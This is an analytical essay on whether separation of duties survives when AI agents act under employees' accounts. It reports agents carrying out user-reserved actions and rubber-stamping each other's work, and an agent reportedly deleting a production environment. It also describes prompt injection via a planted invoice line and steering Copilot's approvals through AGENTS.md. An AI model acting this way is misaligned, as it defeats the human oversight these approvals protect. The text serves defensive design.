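Somebody has to be responsible because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable. They recommend that organisations assign accountability to particular roles in advance, rather than rely on identifying a single culprit later. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes how investigators could trace a token through a chain of delegation to a legal entity, which it calls an A-corp, and to the human behind it. They wouldn't have to settle whether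 "the same" agent had persisted throughout. An organisation could assign responsibility this way in every row of the table, with Alice answering for the orders and Bob for the approvals.

Holding Bob responsible for bad payments gives him a reason to check them, or at least to supervise his agent. But organisations separate duties because they don't consider this incentive sufficient. If they did, they could let Alice order and pay on her own and dismiss her if she stole. The second decision matters because it comes before the money leaves. This is especially important for honest mistakes, because Bob can't correct an error in a payment he never examined, however much he fears the blame.

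The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. In the December AWS outage and another incident, the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. Amazon said the engineer in December had broader permissions than expected. The role of AI in Amazon's outages remains in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the company later deleted the reference. Even if Amazon is right that the December outage was entirely a user's error, a second person's review is partly meant to catch such errors, and AWS introduced mandatory peer review afterwards.

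### Can agents pass approvals through one another?

A common reply to the tool argument is that agents, unlike macros, can get approval from other agents. *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, argues that separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, whereas agents can "by routing through each other". Kovrr gives no data for this. Jing repeats the claim but leaves collusion between agents out of the experiments.

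In Kovrr's example, one agent can draft a payment instruction, another can validate its format and a third can submit it. Together they can make a payment, although nobody granted any of them that authority. This combined power can't be the whole problem, because Clark and Wilson's clerks have it too. Separation of duties always lets a group do what no member can do alone. People can also route a request through a willing colleague, which is the collusion that Clark and Wilson admitted they couldn't prevent.

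The difference, if there is one, is how easily the second party agrees. A colleague who joins a fraud risks being fired and possibly imprisoned, and usually wants something in return. An agent may agree just because another agent asked. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks a permission can send a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. They consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In some systems, an agent can also launch a second agent and have it take the forbidden action. If Alice's agent can get approval from Bob's agent just by asking, Bob's account belongs in $A(d)$ for Alice's agent, and the decision-maker test fails.

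The evidence on how often this would happen is indirect. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. The tool for issuing payments was available throughout. There was no attacker, and nobody told the agents to collude.

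Averaged over five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of agents working as peers did so in 0.7%. The rate was 11.7% in hierarchies, where supervising agents passed work down to others, and 19.8% in hierarchies with three levels of supervision. Agents that lost track of the user's restriction usually did so at the first handoff, when one agent restated the task for another.

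Hierarchies made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out reserved actions in about 1% of tasks, but the rate was 24.9% when Sol supervised a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Xu and colleagues state as a principle that agreement between agents is not authorisation by the user. Their results suggest that agents in a hierarchy often don't follow it. However, the approval requirement in these tasks was only an instruction. A payment system that required Bob's credential would have stopped any agent without it.

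The experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closer to the two-party rule because its agents check each other's work. Each agent in a pair inspected a piece of code, then accepted or rejected its partner's conclusion. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so agents could comply only by rejecting, even though the reward usually favoured accepting.

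Pairs that never received a reward never both accepted each other's work, but many rewarded pairs began to. Cahyono told pairs that had already done so twice that the rewards had stopped. They still accepted each other's work in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model.

This game is artificial, and a rule that nobody can follow encourages evasion, as in Nash and Poland's example of borrowed passwords. Once Cahyono allowed complete logs, the same agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Training can also help. *PROVE* (2026) reports that, in a similar game, both agents in a pair accepted without seeing the log in 65 of 100 episodes before training and in 1 of 100 afterwards.

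So agents don't inevitably approve each other's work without checking it, but they may learn to if the organisation rewards them for clearing requests and makes proper checking impractical. None of these experiments involved two agents using two employees' accounts in a payment system. The fintech startup is closer to an ordinary workplace. No agent there had to persuade another to approve anything, because submitting approvals was part of the approving agent's assigned job.

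## What happens when an agent holding a person's authority is misled?

An outsider can also mislead an agent into misusing a person's authority. Suppose the clerk's agent opens a supplier's invoice containing a line that tells any software reading it to treat the bill as already checked and pay it today. The clerk never sees the line. If the agent obeys, the payment system receives a valid request from the clerk's account, and the supplier has needed neither a password nor an accomplice inside the organisation. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions contained in the material it reads.

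Outsiders misled programs into misusing authority long before language models existed. The best-known case involves a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
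2. Staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
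5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check passed because the customer was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to files in SYSX, including BILL. The operating system never checked whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL, because the request came from the compiler.

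Hardy considered having the compiler reject suspicious file names but found no rule that worked. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added one. The debugging code was correct until someone gave the compiler the licence for an unrelated purpose.

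According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and "no way to keep them apart". It got the customer's rights when the customer ran it, and the licence gave it rights over SYSX. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the fix didn't extend easily to authority over things other than files.

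### Ambient authority and the separation of names from permissions

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, traced the compiler's mistake to two features of the system it ran on.

The first is ambient authority, which a program can use without specifying which permission it relies on or why. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. If permissions had worked like keys, the compiler could have used its own key for its records and the customer's key for the debugging output. The customer's key would not have opened BILL. In the actual system, the compiler could open a file if any of its permissions covered that file.

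The other feature is that naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. The customer supplied the name BILL and the compiler supplied the permission. A capability would have prevented that combination, because it is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use.

Keys alone aren't a complete answer. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every key it holds until one works can still give someone access they shouldn't have, so the program has to keep track of what each key is for.

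Both features are present when an agent uses the clerk's login. A browser attaches the session cookie to each request, whatever prompted the agent to make it, and a login inherited from a terminal works the same way. The invoice names the bank account to pay, while the clerk's login supplies the permission to request a payment. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list discussion that Miller started, the computer scientist Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." An agent that pays invoices does this routinely, because invoices tell the payer where to send the money. A rule against paying accounts named by outsiders would therefore block legitimate payments too.

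### Which older attack does this resemble?

The clerk's agent has one set of rights, whereas Hardy's compiler had two, so whether the agent can be a confused deputy depends on the definition.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrow one. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the agent is a confused deputy when

$$(\text{user},\text{target})\notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent},\text{target})\in R.$$

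The paper's example is an employee who can't open the salary database and asks an agent with administrative rights to read it out. Under the paper's definition, the problem can't arise if the agent has exactly the employee's rights. *DelegateGuard* (2026) defines the problem more broadly, as an agent using a user's authority for some other party or purpose. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a similar definition: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

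The disagreement is mostly about whose rights to compare with the agent's. If we compare them with the supplier's, the narrow condition also holds, because the agent can submit a payment request and the supplier can't. So the agent is a confused deputy in the sense that matters here. Tymshare's fix doesn't help, though, because the agent uses the same authority for the payments the clerk wants and the one the supplier planted, so it has no second authority to switch to. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the traditional cases, where it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, from cases involving an agent, where it is unclear what that party intended.

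A misled agent can also be compared to a Trojan horse, a program that appears useful but secretly exploits the authority of whoever runs it. Hardy called this the "companion problem", because running a program gives it the runner's authority. The agent likewise has a single set of rights, those of the person it acts for. But a Trojan horse's author builds in the harm, so an organisation can look for it before running the program. An agent may handle a thousand invoices properly and then misbehave because of text in the next one.

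Cross-site request forgery is a closer parallel to a misled agent. A person signs in to a website and then visits a hostile page, which makes the browser send a request to the first site. The browser includes the session cookie as usual. Schneier explains in *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* that websites typically verify that a request came from an authorised user's browser, which doesn't show that it came from the user. The security researcher Tyler Close compares the browser to Hardy's compiler in Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*. The browser acts for both its user and the pages it displays, and it cannot indicate which of them a request came from.

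| Case | Whose rights does the program use? | Did the program's author intend harm? | Who makes the harmful choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | Its own and the customer's | No | The customer running it |
| Trojan horse | Those of whoever runs it | Yes | The program's author |
| Cross-site request forgery | The signed-in user's | No | The author of a web page |
| Agent with the clerk's login | The clerk's | No | The author of something the agent reads |

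Request forgery is the closest analogy to a misled agent, but the usual defence against it wouldn't stop the agent. Websites put an unguessable secret in their genuine forms and reject any request without it. This blocks a hostile page because the page doesn't know the secret. A misled agent can open the genuine payment form as a clerk would, so its request would include the secret.

### Whose wish lies behind a request?

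Close believed that request forgery exposed a flaw in access control lists, which record what each account may do with a resource. Most organisations rely on something like them. In *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, Close argues that these lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved. When one party's message causes another party to send its own, the information needed for a correct decision is lost, and access can be decided only by who sent the last message.

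In an example Close (2009) gave on a web-standards mailing list, a photo site and a printing site keep their files with the same storage service.

1. The photo site asks the printing site to start a job. The printing site replies with the address of an empty file for the picture.
2. The photo site asks the storage service to copy the picture to that address.
3. The storage service checks that the photo site may read the picture and write to the address, then copies it.

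If the printing site replies instead with the address of another of the photo site's pictures, the storage service overwrites that picture, because the photo site has permission to write there too. The service cannot detect that the printing site chose the address. Close (2010) later described a variant that leaks data, in which a hostile storage service gives its client the address of a file that only the client can read, and the client copies the contents into storage.

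In the payment case, the supplier corresponds to the printing site, the agent to the photo site, and the payment system to the storage service. Regardless of who prompted the request, the payment system accepts it because the clerk's account is on its list.

Ian Hickson, in the same exchange, replied that the photo site was at fault for trusting hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made, since refusing every address from an outside site would stop the sites from working together. The photo site could compare the address with those of its own pictures. But Hardy had rejected this repair for the compiler because it makes every program responsible for identifying every sensitive resource it might touch. Willison (2009) takes Hickson's side on request forgery, remarking on his blog that if browsers automatically send stored credentials to other sites, the obvious place for a fix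 is the browser.

Close's remedy was to have each request carry its own explicit permission. Jonas Sicking objected that developers could write a library that attached the permission to every request automatically, which would bring back the old problem. Close agreed that poor design could undo the benefit and claimed only that explicit permissions make a safe design possible.

The wider argument never reached a conclusion. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected the paper. Adam Barth, another participant, thought a standards committee was unlikely to resolve a difference in security philosophy dating back to the 1970s, and Maciej Stachowiak doubted that the literature had settled it. Miller (2009) replied that he knew of no paper responding to the confused-deputy analysis. In a separate mailing-list thread headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, a critic complained that advocates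 of capabilities choose favourable examples, and argued that a matching ambiguity arises over who belongs to a group at a given time.

These replies are about where to fix the fault and whether the alternative is better overall. None of them shows how to tell from an access list who chose the address, so they don't refute Close's narrower claim.

More informative tokens do little to change this. A delegation token can name both the clerk and the agent, but it won't name the supplier, who never received any authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where content came from and where it may go. They argue that a system should consult both before it allows an action. The supplier would appear only in the record of content, which an ordinary payment system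 doesn't have. That leaves Hickson's answer of making the program in the middle more careful about what it accepts.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The difficulty with Hickson's answer is that an agent's model receives everything as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers combine their own instructions with untrusted material in a single prompt, then rely on the response as if a firm boundary separated the two, although the model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the tokens so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview.

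Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, or mark the untrusted passages, and both make an attack less likely to work. But the marks are also text, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the right instructions. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

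An agent that pays invoices can't ignore their contents. An invoice should determine the amount of the payment, but not whether the payment needs checking. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the aim as letting information influence a decision without granting authority. Conventional software can do this by reading the amount from one field and its rules from somewhere else. An agent interprets the whole invoice, so it can handle an unfamiliar layout but may also act on a sentence that was never meant as an instruction.

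David C concludes that organisations should limit the harm a misled model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He recommends that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the clerk's agent would lose the right to request payments as soon as it opened a supplier's invoice. This would stop the attack, but somebody or something else would have to submit the request.

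Milder limits can fail to stop a harmful action that is also an ordinary one. *DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor that checks permissions but ignores the content and quantity of what is sent cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Similarly, a rule that lets the agent pay approved suppliers also lets it pay an approved supplier who is cheating.

### How often do these attacks succeed?

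*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same model can be much easier to mislead in one setting than in another. In February 2026 figures that VentureBeat reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts to mislead the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Repeated attempts are realistic for invoices, since a supplier can send one every week.

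Newer models are harder to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic counts resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browsing among the model's largest gains in agent safety tests.

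Gray Swan also runs a recurring public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition's scenarios involve irreversible harm, including unintended financial transactions. The report describes a three-week bounty that several leading laboratories are sponsoring for successful attacks on production agents.

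David C was right that the risk would persist, although it is now small for the best models in many settings. A residual risk of 2% would not by itself make agents unfit for separation of duties, since human clerks fall for fraud too. The control depends on whether the attack that misleads the first party also misleads the second.

### One document, two approvals

Suppose the supervisor also uses an agent, which examines each request and can refuse it. This arrangement passed the decision-maker test in the purchasing example. The clerk's agent reads the invoice with the planted line and requests payment. The supervisor's agent checks the request by opening the same invoice, and reads the same line. If both agents obey it, the payment goes through. The clerk and the supervisor haven't colluded, and neither have their agents, which may never have exchanged a message.

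The protection that remains can be expressed as a probability. Let $q$ be the chance that a hostile invoice misleads the clerk's agent, and let $r$ be the chance that it also misleads the supervisor's agent, given that it has misled the clerk's. The attack succeeds with probability

$$P=q\,r.$$

For example, if $q=0.02$ and the agents are equally resistant and fail independently, $r$ is also 0.02 and the attack succeeds once in 2,500 attempts. If they always fail together, $r$ is 1 and the attack succeeds once in 50 attempts, as often as it would with no second approval.

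The true value of $r$ presumably lies between these extremes. Two agents with the same model and similar instructions are likely to share many weaknesses, though Jing found that repeated runs of one model can differ. Using different models should help, but perhaps less than an organisation would hope. The competition with 464 participants found attack strategies that worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. It also produced 95 attacks that worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so some weaknesses are specific to one model.

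Here one deception can mislead both of Needham's key-holders. Under the decision-maker condition, a supplier who can reliably steer both agents has the clerk's and the supervisor's accounts in $A(d)$, and so can reach both permissions without having an account. An administrator checking the condition would probably miss this, because a list of who holds which credential and whose instructions each agent follows wouldn't include a supplier who sends an invoice next week. The dynamic check would miss it too, because it compares only accounts.

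A forged invoice has always been able to deceive two people, but a supervisor can catch the false claim by looking up the order. Prompt injection can interfere with the check itself by leading the agent to conclude that it doesn't need to look up the order. A supervisor who reads the invoice personally could still be fooled by the forgery, but is unlikely to follow an instruction addressed to software.

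Giving the supervisor's agent a summary instead of the invoice doesn't help much if the clerk's agent writes the summary. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies a chain in which one agent gathers material, another validates it and a third, with greater privileges, acts on it. It warns that the confused-deputy pattern can recur when an agent summarises untrusted content and forwards it to a more privileged one. The supervisor's agent would be safer working from records that the supplier can't write to, such as the original order and the warehouse's confirmation of delivery. Clark and Wilson's four steps already produce these records, provided that the agent that reads the invoices can't also edit the records. Ordinary software should supply the amount and the supplier's account number from the payment request.

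## Do change-approval workflows still put a second person between a change and production?

Change approval applies the two-person rule to software changes. Suppose Alice, a developer, wants to change how her company's website calculates delivery charges, and her team keeps its code on GitHub.

1. Alice copies the main branch, which is the official version of the code, to a branch of her own and edits it there. She saves her work as commits, each labelled with an author's name.
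2. She opens a pull request, which proposes adding her branch to the main one. GitHub records her account as the author.
3. Automated tests run on her branch. On GitHub, teams usually run them through Actions workflows, which are scripts that can also build and deploy software.
4. Bob, a colleague, reads the change and approves it.
5. Someone merges the branch into the main one. GitHub permits this only if the change has the required approvals and has passed the required tests. Alice may do the merging herself.
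6. A deployment system puts the new main branch into production, often without anyone doing anything further.

Only the approval in step 4 compares two accounts. GitHub checks that the account approving the pull request is different from the one that opened it. This is dynamic separation, with the pull request in place of Sandhu's voucher. The tests check the code regardless of who wrote it, and the deployment system typically deploys whatever is in the main branch. So whether Bob has to be involved depends on whose approvals GitHub counts and whether Alice has another way to get changes into production.

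### An agent with its own identity

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent carries out the first two steps on GitHub's servers. Alice assigns it a task, and it writes the code and opens the pull request. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the commits name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. GitHub also signs the commits, and each links to the agent's session log. The record therefore shows that an agent wrote the change and who asked for it, which a borrowed credential usually hides.

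Giving the agent a separate account could have let Alice dictate a change to it and then approve the change herself, as in the last row of the purchasing table. GitHub prevents this by treating her, in effect, as a second author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who requested the work can still approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else must approve before the merge.

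The rule covers the person who asked for the pull request, but other people can also direct the agent. Anyone with write access to the repository (the project's store of code) can mention Copilot in a comment and ask for changes, which it adds directly to the branch by default. If Bob requests a new feature this way and then approves the pull request, he is the only person who has chosen or approved that feature. Alice might object before the merge, but the rule doesn't require her to review the change.

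GitHub also lets the agent push code to only one branch, never the main one, and stops it from opening other repositories. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that all of a repository's branch protections and required checks still apply to the agent.

By default, the workflows that run the tests also don't start on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks a button. Workflows can hold passwords and other secrets, and a pull request can alter the workflow files, so running the tests before anyone has read the change can be dangerous. Since GitHub requires only write access, Alice can apparently click the button herself, so this step doesn't require a second person.

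GitHub lets administrators remove this step because waiting for a click delays test results, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub warns that unreviewed Copilot code may then gain write access to the repository. Excessive permissions in automated builds have caused trouble before. In 2025 someone found a malicious prompt in Amazon Q, AWS's AI coding extension. AWS attributed it to a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions in the project's build configuration, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

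### An agent on the developer's machine

Alice could instead run an agent such as Copilot CLI in her own terminal. Its commits normally carry her name, because Git takes the name from her settings, and they reach GitHub through her login, so GitHub records an ordinary pull request from Alice.

The approval rule works just as well when an agent uses Alice's account. Although this hides the agent's involvement, the account can't approve its own pull request, so the change still needs Bob's approval.

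Alice's team loses the restrictions that GitHub places on the cloud agent. GitHub treats that agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whereas Alice is an insider whose workflows can run immediately. If her account can push directly to the main branch or bypass the approval rule, so can the agent on her machine. Copilot CLI prompts for permission before it modifies files or runs potentially dangerous commands, although developers typically grant it full permissions in advance when they want it to work unattended. Either way, Alice gives the permission, so these prompts don't separate any duties.

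Bob may also be the first person to read the code. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool. When Alice's name is on a change, Bob might reasonably assume that she has read it.

### When Copilot's own approval counts

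Copilot can also review code. Until September 2026 its reviews were only advice, so a team that required one approval still needed a person to give it. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators could let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number.

Copilot's approval feature is in public preview and is off by default. An enterprise's administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn it on for all, some or none of its repositories, or let each repository's administrators choose. Repository administrators can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve, so a team could accept its approval for documentation and still require a person for payment code. If someone adds a commit after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

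Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, even where Copilot approvals are turned off, but the assessment alone doesn't count toward the approval requirement. Where Copilot approvals are turned on, GitHub says they satisfy the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would".

GitHub also advises customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. But if a repository requires one approval and Copilot gives it, the rule no longer requires a human review.

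The file-path limit is a sensible control because changes differ so much in risk, and because Copilot doesn't review some kinds of file at all. These include dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside code that a program uses. A one-line change to one of these can bring in thousands of lines written by strangers. An administrator who turns the feature on should keep files that Copilot doesn't review out of the paths it can approve.

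If Alice administers the repository and her organisation leaves the choice to her, she can turn on Copilot's approvals and no longer need Bob's. For separation of duties, permission to change the approval rule is therefore nearly as powerful as permission to approve.

### Can Copilot approve work that Copilot wrote?

GitHub's two guides to Copilot code review neither forbid Copilot from approving changes it wrote nor expressly permit it, but there are some signs that it can. In late August 2026, GitHub extended full automatic reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot cloud agent, which had previously received only limited ones. A few days later, GitHub let Copilot's reviews count as approvals and listed no exception for changes Copilot had written.

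GitHub requires "someone else" to approve the cloud agent's work. This could mean that a person must approve it, but the wording is too loose to be sure. An administrator who needs to know can use a harmless pull request to test whether a non-human approval counts, and repeat the test from time to time because GitHub warns that the preview may change.

Checking that a change's author and reviewer have different accounts might not prevent one company from supplying both. In GitHub's API, Copilot's reviewer has its own account name, copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot], so it could pass as a second party when an AI agent from the same company wrote the change.

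When Copilot's review finds a fault, a developer can click "Fix with Copilot" to have Copilot's cloud agent commit a repair to the same pull request. The new commit cancels any earlier approval by Copilot, but a repository can have Copilot review every new commit automatically. Copilot may then find the fault, repair it and review the repair, with one person clicking a button to request the repair.

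### Who controls the reviewer's instructions?

Teams can tell Copilot what to look for in a review by keeping instruction files in the repository. Until July 2026, Copilot read these files from the base branch, the branch that would receive the change. If Alice edited the instructions, her edits affected reviews only after somebody had approved and merged them.

GitHub (2026) reversed this on 17 July. Copilot now reads its instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed change, so **whoever writes a change can also rewrite the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it**. This applies to Copilot's own instruction files, to task-specific "skills", and to AGENTS.md, a file of standing rules that many AI tools share. GitHub did this so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. The decision was fairly safe at the time, because a bad instruction could at worst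 produce bad comments, but less than seven weeks later Copilot's reviews could satisfy the approval rule.

Alice could seek Copilot's approval without telling it to approve. GitHub suggests using AGENTS.md to explain which patterns in the code are intentional. Suppose her change omits a check on who may issue refunds, and she adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that the refund service deliberately leaves such checks to another system. Copilot might still report the missing check. But if she can reliably get its approval by describing her code this way, Copilot's account belongs in $A(d)$ for Alice, and the decision-maker test fails.

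The line could also come from a coding agent on Alice's machine that follows a hostile instruction it has read somewhere and writes another into AGENTS.md. Because agents and reviewers both read that file, a single hostile instruction there could mislead both the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it, much as one invoice could mislead both the clerk's agent and the supervisor's.

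Administrators can reduce the risk by keeping instruction files out of the paths that Copilot is allowed to approve, so that changes to them need a person's approval. Alice couldn't get round this by deleting the instruction after Copilot approved, because the deletion would be a new commit, which would cancel the approval. The defence is still incomplete, because Copilot's prompt also includes the pull request's title and description, which Alice writes and which aren't files in the repository.

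### How many people are left?

The table assumes the team requires one approval. It counts everyone who must take part before the change can merge, including the person who started the work.

| Who writes the change | Whose approval satisfies the rule | People required |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | Two |
| An agent on Alice's machine, under her name | Bob | Two, but Alice may not have read the change |
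| Copilot cloud agent, at Alice's request | Bob | Two, but Alice may not have read the change |
| Alice | Copilot | One |
| An agent on Alice's machine, under her name | Copilot | One, who may not have read the change |
| Copilot cloud agent, at Alice's request | Copilot, if GitHub counts it | One, who may not have read the change |
| Another bot, on a schedule | Copilot, if GitHub counts it | None, if merging is also automatic |

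The rows with Bob apply only if he makes the decision himself. At the fintech startup described earlier, an agent submitted approvals through the lead's account. A team that works that way may have one fewer person than the table shows.

When Copilot's approval replaces Bob's, one fewer person checks the change, whichever identity the writing agent uses. GitHub's separate identity for the cloud agent has other benefits, but it doesn't add a person. Copilot may still count as a second decision-maker if it can refuse a change and Alice can't steer it, so a team could still require two parties to approve a change without requiring two people. The value of that second decision depends on whether Copilot's judgement is independent of the author's.

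A team that wants Copilot's review to count without losing Bob's could require two approvals. As a single reviewer, Copilot should be able to supply only one, and Alice can't supply the other. But this takes as much of Bob's time as before, which the team may have hoped to save.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

An approval rule can only stop changes that go through the repository. The December 2025 AWS outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

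The newspaper relied on unnamed Amazon employees, who said that engineers let Kiro make changes and that the agent concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a senior employee from the newspaper's report as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were small but foreseeable. The newspaper also reported that the agent had its operator's permissions and needed no second approval.

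Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (in AWS, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through manual action. It also stressed that the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

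These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon explained why the action was possible, while the employees described how it came to be chosen. A role with too many permissions would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand, as Amazon said, but that doesn't mean an engineer would have done so. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment, so the public record doesn't establish whether the agent made that choice.

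The newspaper and Amazon do disagree about a second incident. The newspaper's sources described two outages involving AI tools, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the company described the other incident as apparently affecting nothing AWS customers would see. Amazon may therefore have been denying only that the incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

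### Direct access to production

In both accounts, one engineer's permissions were enough to disrupt a production service. If the task should need two people, this fails the original static condition with $k=2$, whether or not an agent was involved. No rule for counting pull request approvals would have helped if the engineer or the agent could act on production directly.

Kiro's request for authorisation wouldn't have involved a second person either because, as with Copilot CLI, the person using the tool answers the prompt. An engineer who authorises each step is supervising the agent, which may well prevent mistakes, but nobody else has to approve the change.

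Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production without peer review, "AI or not." Amazon's explanation supports her point, because if any tool could have caused the interruption, the company needed the missing protection before it had agents. The employees' account gives a reason to treat that protection as more urgent now, because an agent can act within seconds on a permission that an engineer rarely thinks about.

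Engineers may need direct access to repair a failed service before a colleague can review a pull request. But engineers also give repair work to agents, and the senior employee's remark suggests that this happened here.

Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for "production access", which appears to put a second person back into a workflow that had none. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't define "peer" or say whether the rule covered access by agents. The definition matters more now that GitHub lets an AI reviewer's approval count like a teammate's.

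It also isn't clear whether the peer approves each command or only an engineer's request for, say, an hour's access. In the second case, an agent can still use the access to delete the environment without the peer having reviewed the deletion.

### Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026 Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, also had outages. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious failures in one week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the incidents. The contributing factors listed in the note included "novel GenAI usage" for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

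According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Wharton reports that Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame, saying that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not that incident's root cause.

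The reported rule is stricter than GitHub's in specifying who the second person should be. Li, Wang and Tripunitara criticised policies that only count users for leaving this out. But the reported rule requires somebody to know which changes are AI-assisted. That is easy when an agent commits under its own name. When an agent works on an engineer's machine and the commits carry the engineer's name, the team needs the engineer to declare the agent's involvement or some other record of its work. A rule that required a second person for every change to production, whoever or whatever wrote it, wouldn't depend on that information.

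## Is the second approval still an independent judgement?

Requiring a second person to approve every change ensures that somebody receives the request, but not that they notice faults the first party missed. Whether they do depends on how often each party misses faults and how often they miss the same ones.

### What a second check adds

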